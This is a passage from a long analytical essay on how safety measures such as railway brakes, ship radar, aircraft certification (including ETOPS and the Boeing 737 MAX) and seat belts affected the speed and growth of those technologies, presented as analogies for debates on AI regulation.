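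Heavier trains need more stopping power. According to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, brakes linked from car to car made longer trains and bigger loads possible. Some companies bought such equipment without a law requiring it. By 1891, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to research notes published by Stanford University.

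But freight cars travelled across the country in other companies' trains. A railroad that paid for air brakes gained little when its cars ran among others without them, so each company had a reason to wait for the rest. The railroad unions, which had grown partly out of efforts to support injured workers and their families, strongly backed legislation, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required power brakes and automatic couplers on trains in interstate commerce.

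The industry still fought for more time to comply. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) reports that violations carried a fine of only $100, and that Congress moved the deadline from 1898 to 1900 and then, for air brakes, to 1903.

Aldrich's figures for trainmen, the workers most exposed to these dangers, give a mixed picture. Subtracting coupling and braking deaths from the total gives the row for other causes:

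| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The death rate from coupling and braking together fell by 44% between 1889 and 1901. The rate from all causes fell by only 14%, because deaths from other causes rose enough to cancel 46% of the improvement. If heavier and faster traffic caused that whole increase, railroads traded that share of the safety gain for speed. The figures can't establish that cause, since they don't separate collisions from other accidents or show how much freight each worker moved. The low total for 1895 is probably partly due to the slump that followed the Panic of 1893.

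Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that American fatality rates fell by 63% between 1889–92 and 1908–10. British trainmen started from a much lower death rate, 4.26 per 1,000, which fell by 48% over the same years. The American decline fits the accidents that couplers and brakes could prevent better than it fits all railroad deaths. American railroads killed nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others in 1907, according to the publisher's description of *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010).

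### Eighteen hours to Chicago

In 1908 the New York Central cut its best train's New York to Chicago run to 18 hours, to match the rival Pennsylvania Railroad. Time reported that a series of wrecks and a public outcry followed, and in 1912 the two companies agreed to go back to 20 hours.

Over 960 miles, the faster schedule meant averaging 53 miles an hour instead of 48, which lengthens the stopping distance by 23%. The wrecks may have had other causes, and without accident rates for both schedules nobody can say how much the extra speed contributed. Still, better brakes had not removed the limit on speed. The public would not accept the accidents it associated with an 18-hour run, and the competitors slowed down together, which is the kind of restraint Schumpeter was defending when he wrote about brakes.

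In June 1913 an express at Stamford, Connecticut, ran into the back of a train that was waiting for an electric locomotive. The driver had passed a stop signal in broad daylight on straight track and braked too late. At 50 miles an hour, a driver who reacts ten seconds late has already travelled 244 yards, almost the whole stopping distance allowed by the 1875 standard.

Westinghouse, who had done more than anyone else to help trains stop, responded with a letter that The New York Times published on 4 August 1913. The Westinghouse Legacy describes the letter as an analysis of the physics of rail travel and a call for national standards and speed limits that would not sacrifice public safety to profit.

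### Radar and speed in fog

Radar is more like a signal than a brake, because it can warn a captain about another ship but cannot stop his own. In the 1950s the rules of navigation required moderate speed in fog, slow enough for a ship to stop within half the distance its crew could see. *Uneasy Lies the Head* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1957), by a ship's engineer, estimated that a liner at full speed would travel three or four miles before its engines could stop and reverse. Under that rule, a liner needed at least six miles of visibility to travel at full speed.

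Liner captains ignored the rule. The engineer had made about 200 Atlantic crossings and could not remember his ship ever slowing down for fog in the open sea. Companies set schedules that required close to a ship's top speed, and officials asked captains who arrived late why other ships had been on time. He made most of his crossings before ships had radar, and he said that radar had not made the liners any faster and did not excuse excessive speed. If he was right, citing radar to defend that speed was a legitimising use, because the liners had already travelled that fast without it.

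The Pilot's *Fog & Pilotage* gives a different history for coastal waters, where prudent navigators without radar often anchored until fog cleared. Radar let them continue, and once crews had learned to keep to schedule with it, commercial pressure from owners pushed them towards full speed. Vinagre-Ríos and Iglesias-Baniela, in *Human Element in Shipping Casualties as a Process of Risk Homeostasis* (2013), likewise argue that decision-makers in the shipping business, attracted by large profits, drive the risks that vessels take.

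Radar had limits that enthusiasts overlooked. Taussig (1949) reports in *Radar, Collisions, and the Rules of the Road* that about twenty collisions had already involved ships with radar. One naval ship's radar screen blurred whenever she sounded her fog signal. Another ship hit a low wooden barge, which radar detects poorly. A tug won publicity by steaming down the Hudson River at 12 knots in dense fog, guided by radar, but Taussig thought it had simply been lucky.

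On the night of 25 July 1956, the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm approached each other in an area of fog off Nantucket. Both had working radar. The Stockholm was making 18 knots, her full speed. The Andrea Doria's captain said he had slowed down, but the engineer calculated that she still needed about 22.5 knots to arrive at the published time. The ships first sighted each other at two miles or less, about three minutes before the collision. They turned into each other's path, and the Stockholm's bow tore into the Andrea Doria. Points East gives the deaths as 46 on the Andrea Doria and five on the Stockholm. The owners ended the court case before any ruling on blame.

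WorkBoat's *Learning from Experience, Part III* calls it a "classic radar-assisted collision". In *Normal Accidents*, excerpted by How We Learn Reading Room (2022), Perrow wrote of "noncollision course collisions", in which ships that would have passed safely turn into each other's path. Radar of that period made such mistakes easier to make, because an operator needed several minutes to work out another ship's course and several more to notice a change.

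### What the collision counts show

Collisions in the English Channel area rose from 60 in the eight years to May 1963 to 94 in the next eight. Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, thought radar was quite likely to blame, because it encouraged mariners to take greater risks than the equipment allowed. But collision counts are hard to interpret without knowing the number of ships. Cockcroft (1976), in *Statistics of Collisions at Sea*, found that the world's ships at risk had almost doubled in twenty years while collisions had not become more frequent. The number of ships lost in collisions also nearly doubled, so each ship's chance of being lost that way hardly changed.

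A later count supports him. Cockcroft (1982), in *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions*, found between 57 and 94 collisions a year in Lloyd's reports from 1956 to 1980, with no lasting rise. If the number of collisions stayed level while the fleet doubled, the rate per ship roughly halved. *The Statistics of Collisions at Sea* (1963) reported 1.2 collisions per day of fog off north-west Europe in 1959, with no significant rise in that rate during radar's early years.

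Radar did not make fog safe, however. Of the 732 collisions that Cockcroft studied in detail, 68% happened in poor visibility, although ships spend little of their time in it. *Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Restricted Visibility* (Barratt, 1976) reported that in the Dover Strait the share was over 80%, and that most of the ships carried radar. That doesn't show that radar caused the collisions, because once most ships carry it, most ships in collisions will too. Proving Phillips's theory would require comparing similar ships with and without radar, including how fast each group ran in fog.

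Cockcroft credited much of the later improvement off north-west Europe to traffic separation, which gives ships travelling in opposite directions their own lanes. A scheme had been in force in the Dover Strait since 1967. It reduced head-on meetings, the most dangerous kind in fog, without relying on each captain to read a radar screen correctly. The scheme depended on captains keeping to their lanes, but in *Dover Strait Routing* the tanker captain Munday complained that he met a ship going the wrong way on nearly every passage.

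## Aircraft regulation and certification since 1926

Air travel is the best evidence that safety rules can speed up a technology, and advocates of AI regulation often cite it. American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal rules before they had a mass market. Flying then grew enormously, while each flight became far safer. In aviation, pace means the amount of flying and the routes available, and for manufacturers it also means how soon a new model enters service.

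### Why the industry asked for rules

In the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could buy a war-surplus aeroplane and sell rides in it. The new airlines had to attract passengers who had read about the crashes. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, lists the airlines' problems as public scepticism, inadequate aircraft, no airports or marked airways, and no liability insurance. An uninsured airline could lose all its investors' money in a single crash.

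Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, but the industry did ask for regulation. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history from today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes commercial interests pressing for safety standards because they feared chaos in the skies. Another FAA history says industry leaders believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. They may also have welcomed rules that would drive out cheap competitors flying old machines.

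The U.S. Congress's *Air Commerce Act*, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. It also gave him the duty "to foster air commerce", including by encouraging airports and airways. Because the law both imposed safety checks and gave airlines navigation aids they could not have afforded themselves, it is hard to say which of the two helped them grow.

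### Passengers and deaths before and after the Act

American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, roughly 170,000 in 1929 and around 400,000 in 1930. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* credits the Air Commerce Act of 1926 with creating the conditions for this growth, but other causes also contributed.

The Kelly Act of 1925 had already given paid airmail routes to private contractors, and Downs says it drew in big business and influential investors. Few airlines could make a profit from passengers alone until the Douglas DC-3 entered service in 1936. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in May 1927 also changed how the public saw flying, and the steepest growth in passengers came after it. Europe was ahead of the United States in passenger traffic, and a board appointed by Coolidge attributed this to America's lack of airports and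 other facilities.

Deaths are harder to compare because nobody kept complete national records before the Act. According to commonly quoted figures for 1924, there was one death for every 13,500 miles flown by itinerant commercial pilots and one for every 463,000 miles flown by the Post Office's airmail service. The Post Office already examined its pilots and inspected its aircraft regularly, so safety rules probably lowered the hazard rate, but an operator could adopt them without waiting for Congress.

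Time's calculations from official figures for the second half of 1929 implied that someone flying on scheduled airlines might have an accident once in about 200,000 miles and die after about 1.06 million, compared with about 370,000 miles per death in other civil flying. By 1934, Time reported, airlines were flying nearly 700,000 miles per accident, so the accident rate had fallen by about 70% in five years. Accidents fell from 101 in 1933 to 73 in 1934, but passenger deaths rose from 8 to 21. Deaths were so few that one bad crash could change the annual total substantially.

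Better aircraft explain some of this improvement, but regulation influenced which aircraft airlines bought. In 1931 a TWA Fokker airliner with wooden wings crashed in Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. The Commerce Department temporarily grounded that model, and TWA asked manufacturers for an all-metal replacement. The design Douglas produced in response led to the DC-3.

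Insurers were still wary of flying six years after the Act. According to America's Best History, a $5,000 policy for an air trip cost two dollars in 1932, eight times the 25 cents charged for the same cover on a railway journey. The Act was probably one of several things that commercial aviation needed, but no comparison isolates its effect from those of mail payments and airways.

The long-run record is much clearer. The figures below come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, and the averages and rates are calculated from them.

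| US airlines | Aircraft-miles a year (millions) | Fatal accidents a year | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1,130 | 17 | 1.50 |
| 1965 | 1,536 | 9 | 0.59 |
| 2006–2010 (average) | 7,888 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

Between 1960 and the late 2000s, flying increased sevenfold (m = 7) and the hazard rate fell about 74-fold (k = 74), so extra flying offset about 8% of the safety gain. Measured from 1965, a safer year, the share is about 15%. Neither miners' lamps nor ships' radar produced a comparable result. The rest of the world shows the same pattern over a shorter period. In *Worldwide Airline Fatalities*, passenger deaths fall from 742 in 1988 to 587 in 2007, and the death rate for the distance flown falls by more than three quarters.

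Flying became safer partly because of certification and partly because of jet engines, radar, simulators and cockpit warning systems. Regulators also made many of these improvements compulsory, so an airline that paid for them did not have to compete against one that hadn't.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

In March 1927, the Commerce Department issued the first US type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, for a small biplane called the Buhl Airster. Before a company can deliver an airliner today, its factory also needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The airline that flies it also needs approval.

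The regulator writes the requirements. When a company applies for certification, the two sides first agree which rules cover the design, and the regulator adds special conditions for any new feature that the existing rules don't address. The company then proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, ground test or flight test.

Many certification tests are simple to describe. The wing must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The engine must contain the fragments if a fan blade breaks off at full speed. The aircraft must take off safely after losing an engine. A full load of people must get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits. Another laboratory can repeat such a test and should get the same result.

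Tests cannot directly establish how often a rare combination of faults will occur, so engineers calculate it. The usual target for a fault that would destroy the aircraft is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Regulators arrived at it from past accidents. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind, each may use up only a hundredth of that allowance:

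10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Engineers cannot fly a prototype for a billion hours to check the estimated failure rate, so the estimate depends on their having thought of every important fault and on their assumptions about how pilots will react.

The FAA issues the type certificate, but it does not check every calculation. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to examine much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the design best, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace them. But they are paid by the manufacturer, which has a delivery date to meet.

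### What two crashes cost de Havilland

In May 1952 the British airline BOAC began the world's first jet airliner service with the de Havilland Comet. American manufacturers had nothing comparable to sell. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC stopped flying Comets while engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the accident. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

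Investigators at Farnborough put a Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. They used water, as boiler inspectors did, to avoid an explosion. The cabin tore open near the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had expected a working life of about 10,000 flights. The Comet lost near Elba had made about 1,290 pressurised flights, and the other lost Comet about 900.

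De Havilland had tested the cabin for metal fatigue, and one test section survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier subjected the same section to twice the normal pressure, which slightly stretched the metal at the most vulnerable points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a production aircraft. As a result, the company greatly overestimated how long the cabin would last.

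A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding. Boeing's 707 followed later the same month, so de Havilland's lead had shrunk from several years to a few weeks. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions, while Boeing sold more than 800 707s. The crashes contributed to this gap, but the 707 also carried many more passengers and might have won much of the market anyway. Because the inquiry into the crashes was public, Boeing and other competitors learned what had caused them and built safer aircraft, while de Havilland bore most of the losses.

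### Crossing oceans on two engines

The rules for long flights in twin-engine aircraft come closest to a clean example of safety evidence removing a limit. According to EncycloReader, a 1936 rule kept commercial flights within 100 miles of a suitable airport, and in 1953 US authorities replaced it with a rule that twin-engine aircraft stay within 60 minutes of one, flying on a single engine. A jet covers roughly 400 nautical miles in that time, so twins crossing the North Atlantic had to detour to stay within reach of Greenland and Iceland, while three- and four-engine aircraft could fly straight across.

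By the early 1980s jet engines had become far more reliable than the piston engines regulators had in mind in 1953, but the head of the FAA reportedly told Boeing that it would be a cold day in hell before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water. The FAA changed its position in 1985 and offered exceptions to airlines that could justify them. The industry calls these exceptions ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations.

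The permission came in stages:

- To fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, an airline needed a combination of aircraft and engine that had built up about 250,000 engine hours in service, with no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine hours. The airline itself normally needed a year's experience with that combination, and it had to meet extra maintenance and planning rules.
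- From 1988 it could apply for 180 minutes after a year of flying at 120, if the shutdown rate had fallen to about 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours.
- In 1995 the Boeing 777 received approval for 180 minutes before it carried its first passengers. Extensive ground and flight testing took the place of the service record.

A short calculation explains why the shutdown rate mattered so much. Let r be the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour, T the length of the flight in hours and d the hours needed to reach an airport on the other engine. Either engine may fail first, with a chance of about 2rT. The other then has a chance of about rd of failing during the diversion. The chance of losing both is therefore about

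P = 2 × r² × T × d.

For a seven-hour crossing, treating the whole flight as if it were the full diversion time from an airport:

| Diversion limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.3 (assumed for an older engine) | 1 in 790,000 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 14 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 60 million |

The risk that a twin-engine aircraft loses both engines rises in proportion to the diversion time and to the square of the engine shutdown rate. A twin approved for 180 minutes could fly 50% farther from an airport than one approved for 120, but its risk was less than a quarter as high because the FAA also required more reliable engines. Without that requirement, the risk would have risen by half.

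The formula's weak point is its assumption that the two engines fail independently. Suppose one shutdown in every hundred has a cause that also stops the other engine. At the 180-minute shutdown rate, the chance of losing both becomes about 1 in 360,000 per flight, more than 160 times the figure in the table. Mechanics created such a shared cause in 1983 when they left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and in 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat flight over the Atlantic. Both aircraft landed safely. ETOPS rules therefore also restrict maintenance, for instance by discouraging airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit.

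*ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013), a law review history, says the ETOPS system has enormously influenced the aviation industry. Twin-engine aircraft went on to dominate long-distance flying, and their fuel savings gave airlines a strong reason to want them. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) proposed applying some of the requirements to aircraft with more than two engines. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) did so, but exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule.

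The objection that ETOPS merely relaxed an outdated rule is partly right. The government had imposed the 60-minute limit, which may have held back twin-engine aircraft for years after it stopped protecting anyone, and engine makers had their own commercial reasons to improve reliability. But ETOPS also let airlines earn valuable routes by preventing engine shutdowns, and the FAA could check their record against a numerical standard before allowing them to fly farther.

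### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. An amended certificate saves time because unchanged parts of the design often have to meet only older rules.

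The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which altered its handling in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

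Engineers originally designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing they increased this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system's use to lower speeds. Key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and react within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

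The same investigation described heavy pressure over schedule and training. Boeing hung a countdown clock in a MAX conference room, much as NASA gave shuttle staff countdown screensavers. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. A Boeing pilot persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, so most pilots had never heard of it.

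Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated almost nine in ten of the plane's certification plans to them. In an internal survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on both flights. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance errors and problems with the crew's response, and some American critics put more of the blame on the pilots. But Boeing had sold the MAX as an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly with little new training, so its design had to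 cope with ordinary crews and maintenance.

The two crashes occurred in somewhat more than half a million flights, a rate of three to four per million. That was more than ten times the fatal accident rate of the previous 737 generation. After the first crash, Boeing called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The FAA estimated at the time that, without changes to the aircraft, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

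Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. In *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Levin (2020) put the losses in the billions of dollars, and common estimates of the direct cost are about $20 billion. The training discount would have cost $300 million on 300 aircraft. Boeing's airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 157 in 2020, although the pandemic caused part of that fall. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

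In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee's finding that both Boeing and the FAA had missed chances to put the design on a safer course.

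Airlines and foreign regulators trusted the FAA's certificate because its certification system had worked well for decades. That trust let Boeing deliver the 737 MAX quickly. But the FAA had certified the plane without either the agency or Boeing properly examining the feature that caused the crashes.

### Reform and production since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It strengthened requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots behave. The FAA had taken over the final checks on each new MAX in 2019, and in 2022 it stopped Boeing from certifying its own 787s.

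In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not properly secured it after a repair. The fault was in production, not in the certified design. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

These controls have since loosened. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did the final checks in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Boeing and the FAA had been reaching similar findings, and the monthly limit had risen to 47 by then.

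Boeing has not been able to use the whole allowance. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Boeing was still building 42 aircraft a month because of delays in its wing shop. Production was now limited by the factory rather than the regulator. A new assembly line in Everett, Washington, could add capacity, but *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from it.

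New versions of the MAX waited years for approval. The FAA certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026) and the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, after nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. It has an improved system for measuring the angle that was wrongly reported to MCAS. Boeing must install related protections on existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, more than a decade after the first crash.

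Airlines had kept 1,555 MAX 10s on order, so the wait delayed sales without destroying demand. Foreign regulators also now examine Boeing's designs more closely than they once did, and a manufacturer loses time when regulators stop relying on one another's findings. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that in early December Canada was still weeks away from approving the MAX 10.

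It is too early to know whether oversight has improved enough. In March 2026, a Transportation Department watchdog told Congress that the FAA had too few inspectors to complete every required inspection and sometimes inspected by video instead (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026). In November, the department's inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA supervises manufacturers and their suppliers.

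### Why the argument works better for aircraft

Airliner crashes are hard to hide. Wreckage and flight recorders often reveal what went wrong, and passenger lists show who died. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is separate from the FAA and can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The 1926 Act had put promotion, regulation and accident investigation in one department, and Congress did not make the Board fully independent until 1975.

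Airlines also lose money when passengers are afraid, and one airline's crash can frighten another's customers. This gives competitors an unusual reason to share safety data and accept common rules. But passengers' fear puts pressure on a manufacturer mostly after people have died. It did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because passengers could not see how MCAS worked and airlines were glad to save on training.

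Another advantage of aviation is that major scheduled US airlines make millions of flights a year, so a change in the accident rate eventually becomes visible. These airlines had no onboard deaths in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. In January 2025, a collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people, so a year without deaths is weak evidence about the next one.

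A new model has no safety record. To be 95% confident that its fatal accident rate is below one per million flights, a regulator would need about three million flights without a fatal accident. The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes long before it reached that number. Until then, the reliability of a certificate depends on the tests and on the independence of the people who check them.

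## Seat belts, car safety law and driver behaviour since 1956

Advocates of AI regulation and companies that sell AI products both use the seat belt as an example. They often merge three claims: that belts save lives, that belts change how people drive, and that belts helped turn the car into a mass product. The evidence is strong for the first, mixed for the second and almost entirely against the third. In this section, "pace" means how fast people drive and how many miles they cover.

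A seat belt protects the people in a car only once a crash has begun and, unlike a brake, does not change the distance the car needs to stop. An unbelted driver keeps moving after the front of the car has hit something, then stops within inches against the steering wheel or windscreen. A belt ties the driver to the car, so the driver slows down over the longer distance in which the front crumples and the belt stretches. The average deceleration from speed v over distance d is v²/2d. From 30 miles an hour, that is about 15 times the acceleration of gravity over two feet and about 90 times over four inches.

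Belts therefore lower the harm per crash. They can raise speed only by making drivers more willing to go fast, because unlike railway brakes, they can't lift a physical limit on speed.

### Mass motoring came first

Americans had about 65 million motor vehicles in 1956, the year Ford tried to sell cars by promoting their safety. By 1967, the last year before federal rules required seat belts in new cars, they had about 97 million, or one for every two people.

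Ford's 1956 models came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel meant to give way in a crash. Buyers could pay extra for padding and lap belts, though by a commonly quoted figure only 2% chose the belts. The whole car market shrank that year. Ford built about 3% fewer cars than in the previous model year, while Chevrolet, which had not made safety its theme, built about 8% fewer. But Chevrolet outsold Ford, and much of the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Neither comparison isolates the effect of Ford's safety campaign, because the two companies' cars also differed in styling, engines and price.

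In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, which holds the chest as well as the hips. Volvo let every other manufacturer use the patent for free. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post that applies the history of car safety to the technology industry, attributes this decision to Volvo's wish to market its cars as safe.

American law changed after the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. About 49,000 Americans died in car crashes that year. According to *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* (Keller, 2017), the book's main charge was that manufacturers knew about cheap protection such as belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns, but left it out because drawing attention to danger might put buyers off. General Motors made $1.7 billion in profit in 1964 and gave $1 million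 to outside research on accidents. The company hired private investigators to look into Nader's life, and the resulting scandal helped his cause. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966.

Some US states required seat belts in new cars before the first federal safety standards took effect in 1968. *Give PrEP a chance*, a public health article, puts the number of these federal standards at 29. Besides belts, they covered steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels.

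Most Americans then had seat belts in their cars but didn't wear them. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing them compulsory in 1970, but no American state did so until New York in December 1984. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) reports that belt use in New York was 16% before the law and 52% immediately after it. By the end of 1995, every state except New Hampshire had a belt law that covered adults.

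### What carmakers said against the rules

Henry Ford II, head of the Ford Motor Company, called many of the first standards "unreasonable, arbitrary, and technically unfeasible" and warned that if Ford could not meet them in time, "we'll have to close down". According to Third Bit, manufacturers argued at every step that the rule was premature, that it would raise costs and kill innovation, and that customers would choose safety features if they wanted them.

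Ford stayed open, and Robert Lutz, a former senior executive at Ford, Chrysler and General Motors, later conceded that regulation had set "ground rules where everybody has to do something", so nobody had to fear a competitive disadvantage. The same fear had affected American railroads in the 1880s, when each company had a reason to wait for the others before fitting air brakes. Keller goes further, arguing that the rules forced American carmakers to innovate and helped their profits. Lutz's remark supports the narrower point that common rules made safety spending less risky for each firm, but it is not evidence that the rules led Americans to buy more cars.

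### Peltzman's test

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the new standards had saved any lives. He fitted an equation to annual American road death rates from 1947 to 1965, using income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors. He then used it to predict the death rate in later years without regulation. In the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant compared this prediction with the actual death rate and couldn't find any benefit from regulation.

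Engineering studies had implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that drivers' responses and the safety that people would have bought anyway offset this gain almost completely. His data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. He felt surest that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a statement that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reproduces.

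In Peltzman's theory, drivers trade safety for what he called driving intensity, which includes arriving sooner. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber. In the simple model, the devices should have made k about 1.2, and drivers' behaviour brought it back to about 1.

In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, the safety researcher Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that needed separate treatment and had used poor proxies for some of the causes. The number of motorcycles registered in the United States, for example, roughly doubled between 1965 and 1970, so more riders would have died even if car drivers had behaved as before. When Robertson allowed for motorcycles and removed the distorting measures, the same model implied that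 regulation had reduced deaths. Pedestrian deaths had not changed.

Peltzman's longer study that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more guarded. Its abstract calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is much less than a complete offset and closer to what Crandall and Graham later found.

The study is also a weak test of seat belts in particular. Few Americans wore them in those years, whereas collapsible steering columns and tougher windscreens protect people automatically.

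The economist David Henderson, who attended a workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, recalls in Econlib that he raised a different objection. If safer cars let people drive more intensely, the time they save is a benefit that a count of deaths misses. This complicates the use of seat belts as evidence that safety brings speed, because belts can make drivers faster only if something like Peltzman's effect exists, and the larger that effect is, the fewer lives belts save. The full engineering estimate of lives saved holds only if drivers did not speed up at all.

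### What the belt-wearing laws did

Laws requiring people to wear belts allow a better test, because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They compared surveys of belt use with deaths among people in cars, whom a belt can protect, and deaths among people outside them, mostly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A belt can affect people outside the car only by changing how the driver behaves, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in this group should rise.

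A simple comparison of states is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav first allowed for permanent differences between states. They then used only the part of belt use that the laws themselves explained, on the reasoning that the date of a law depended mainly on politics and legislative timetables. The sign of the result changed along the way:

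| Change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by a tenth | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Allowing for permanent differences between states | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes in belt use explained by laws | −1.3% | −0.4% (indistinguishable from zero) |

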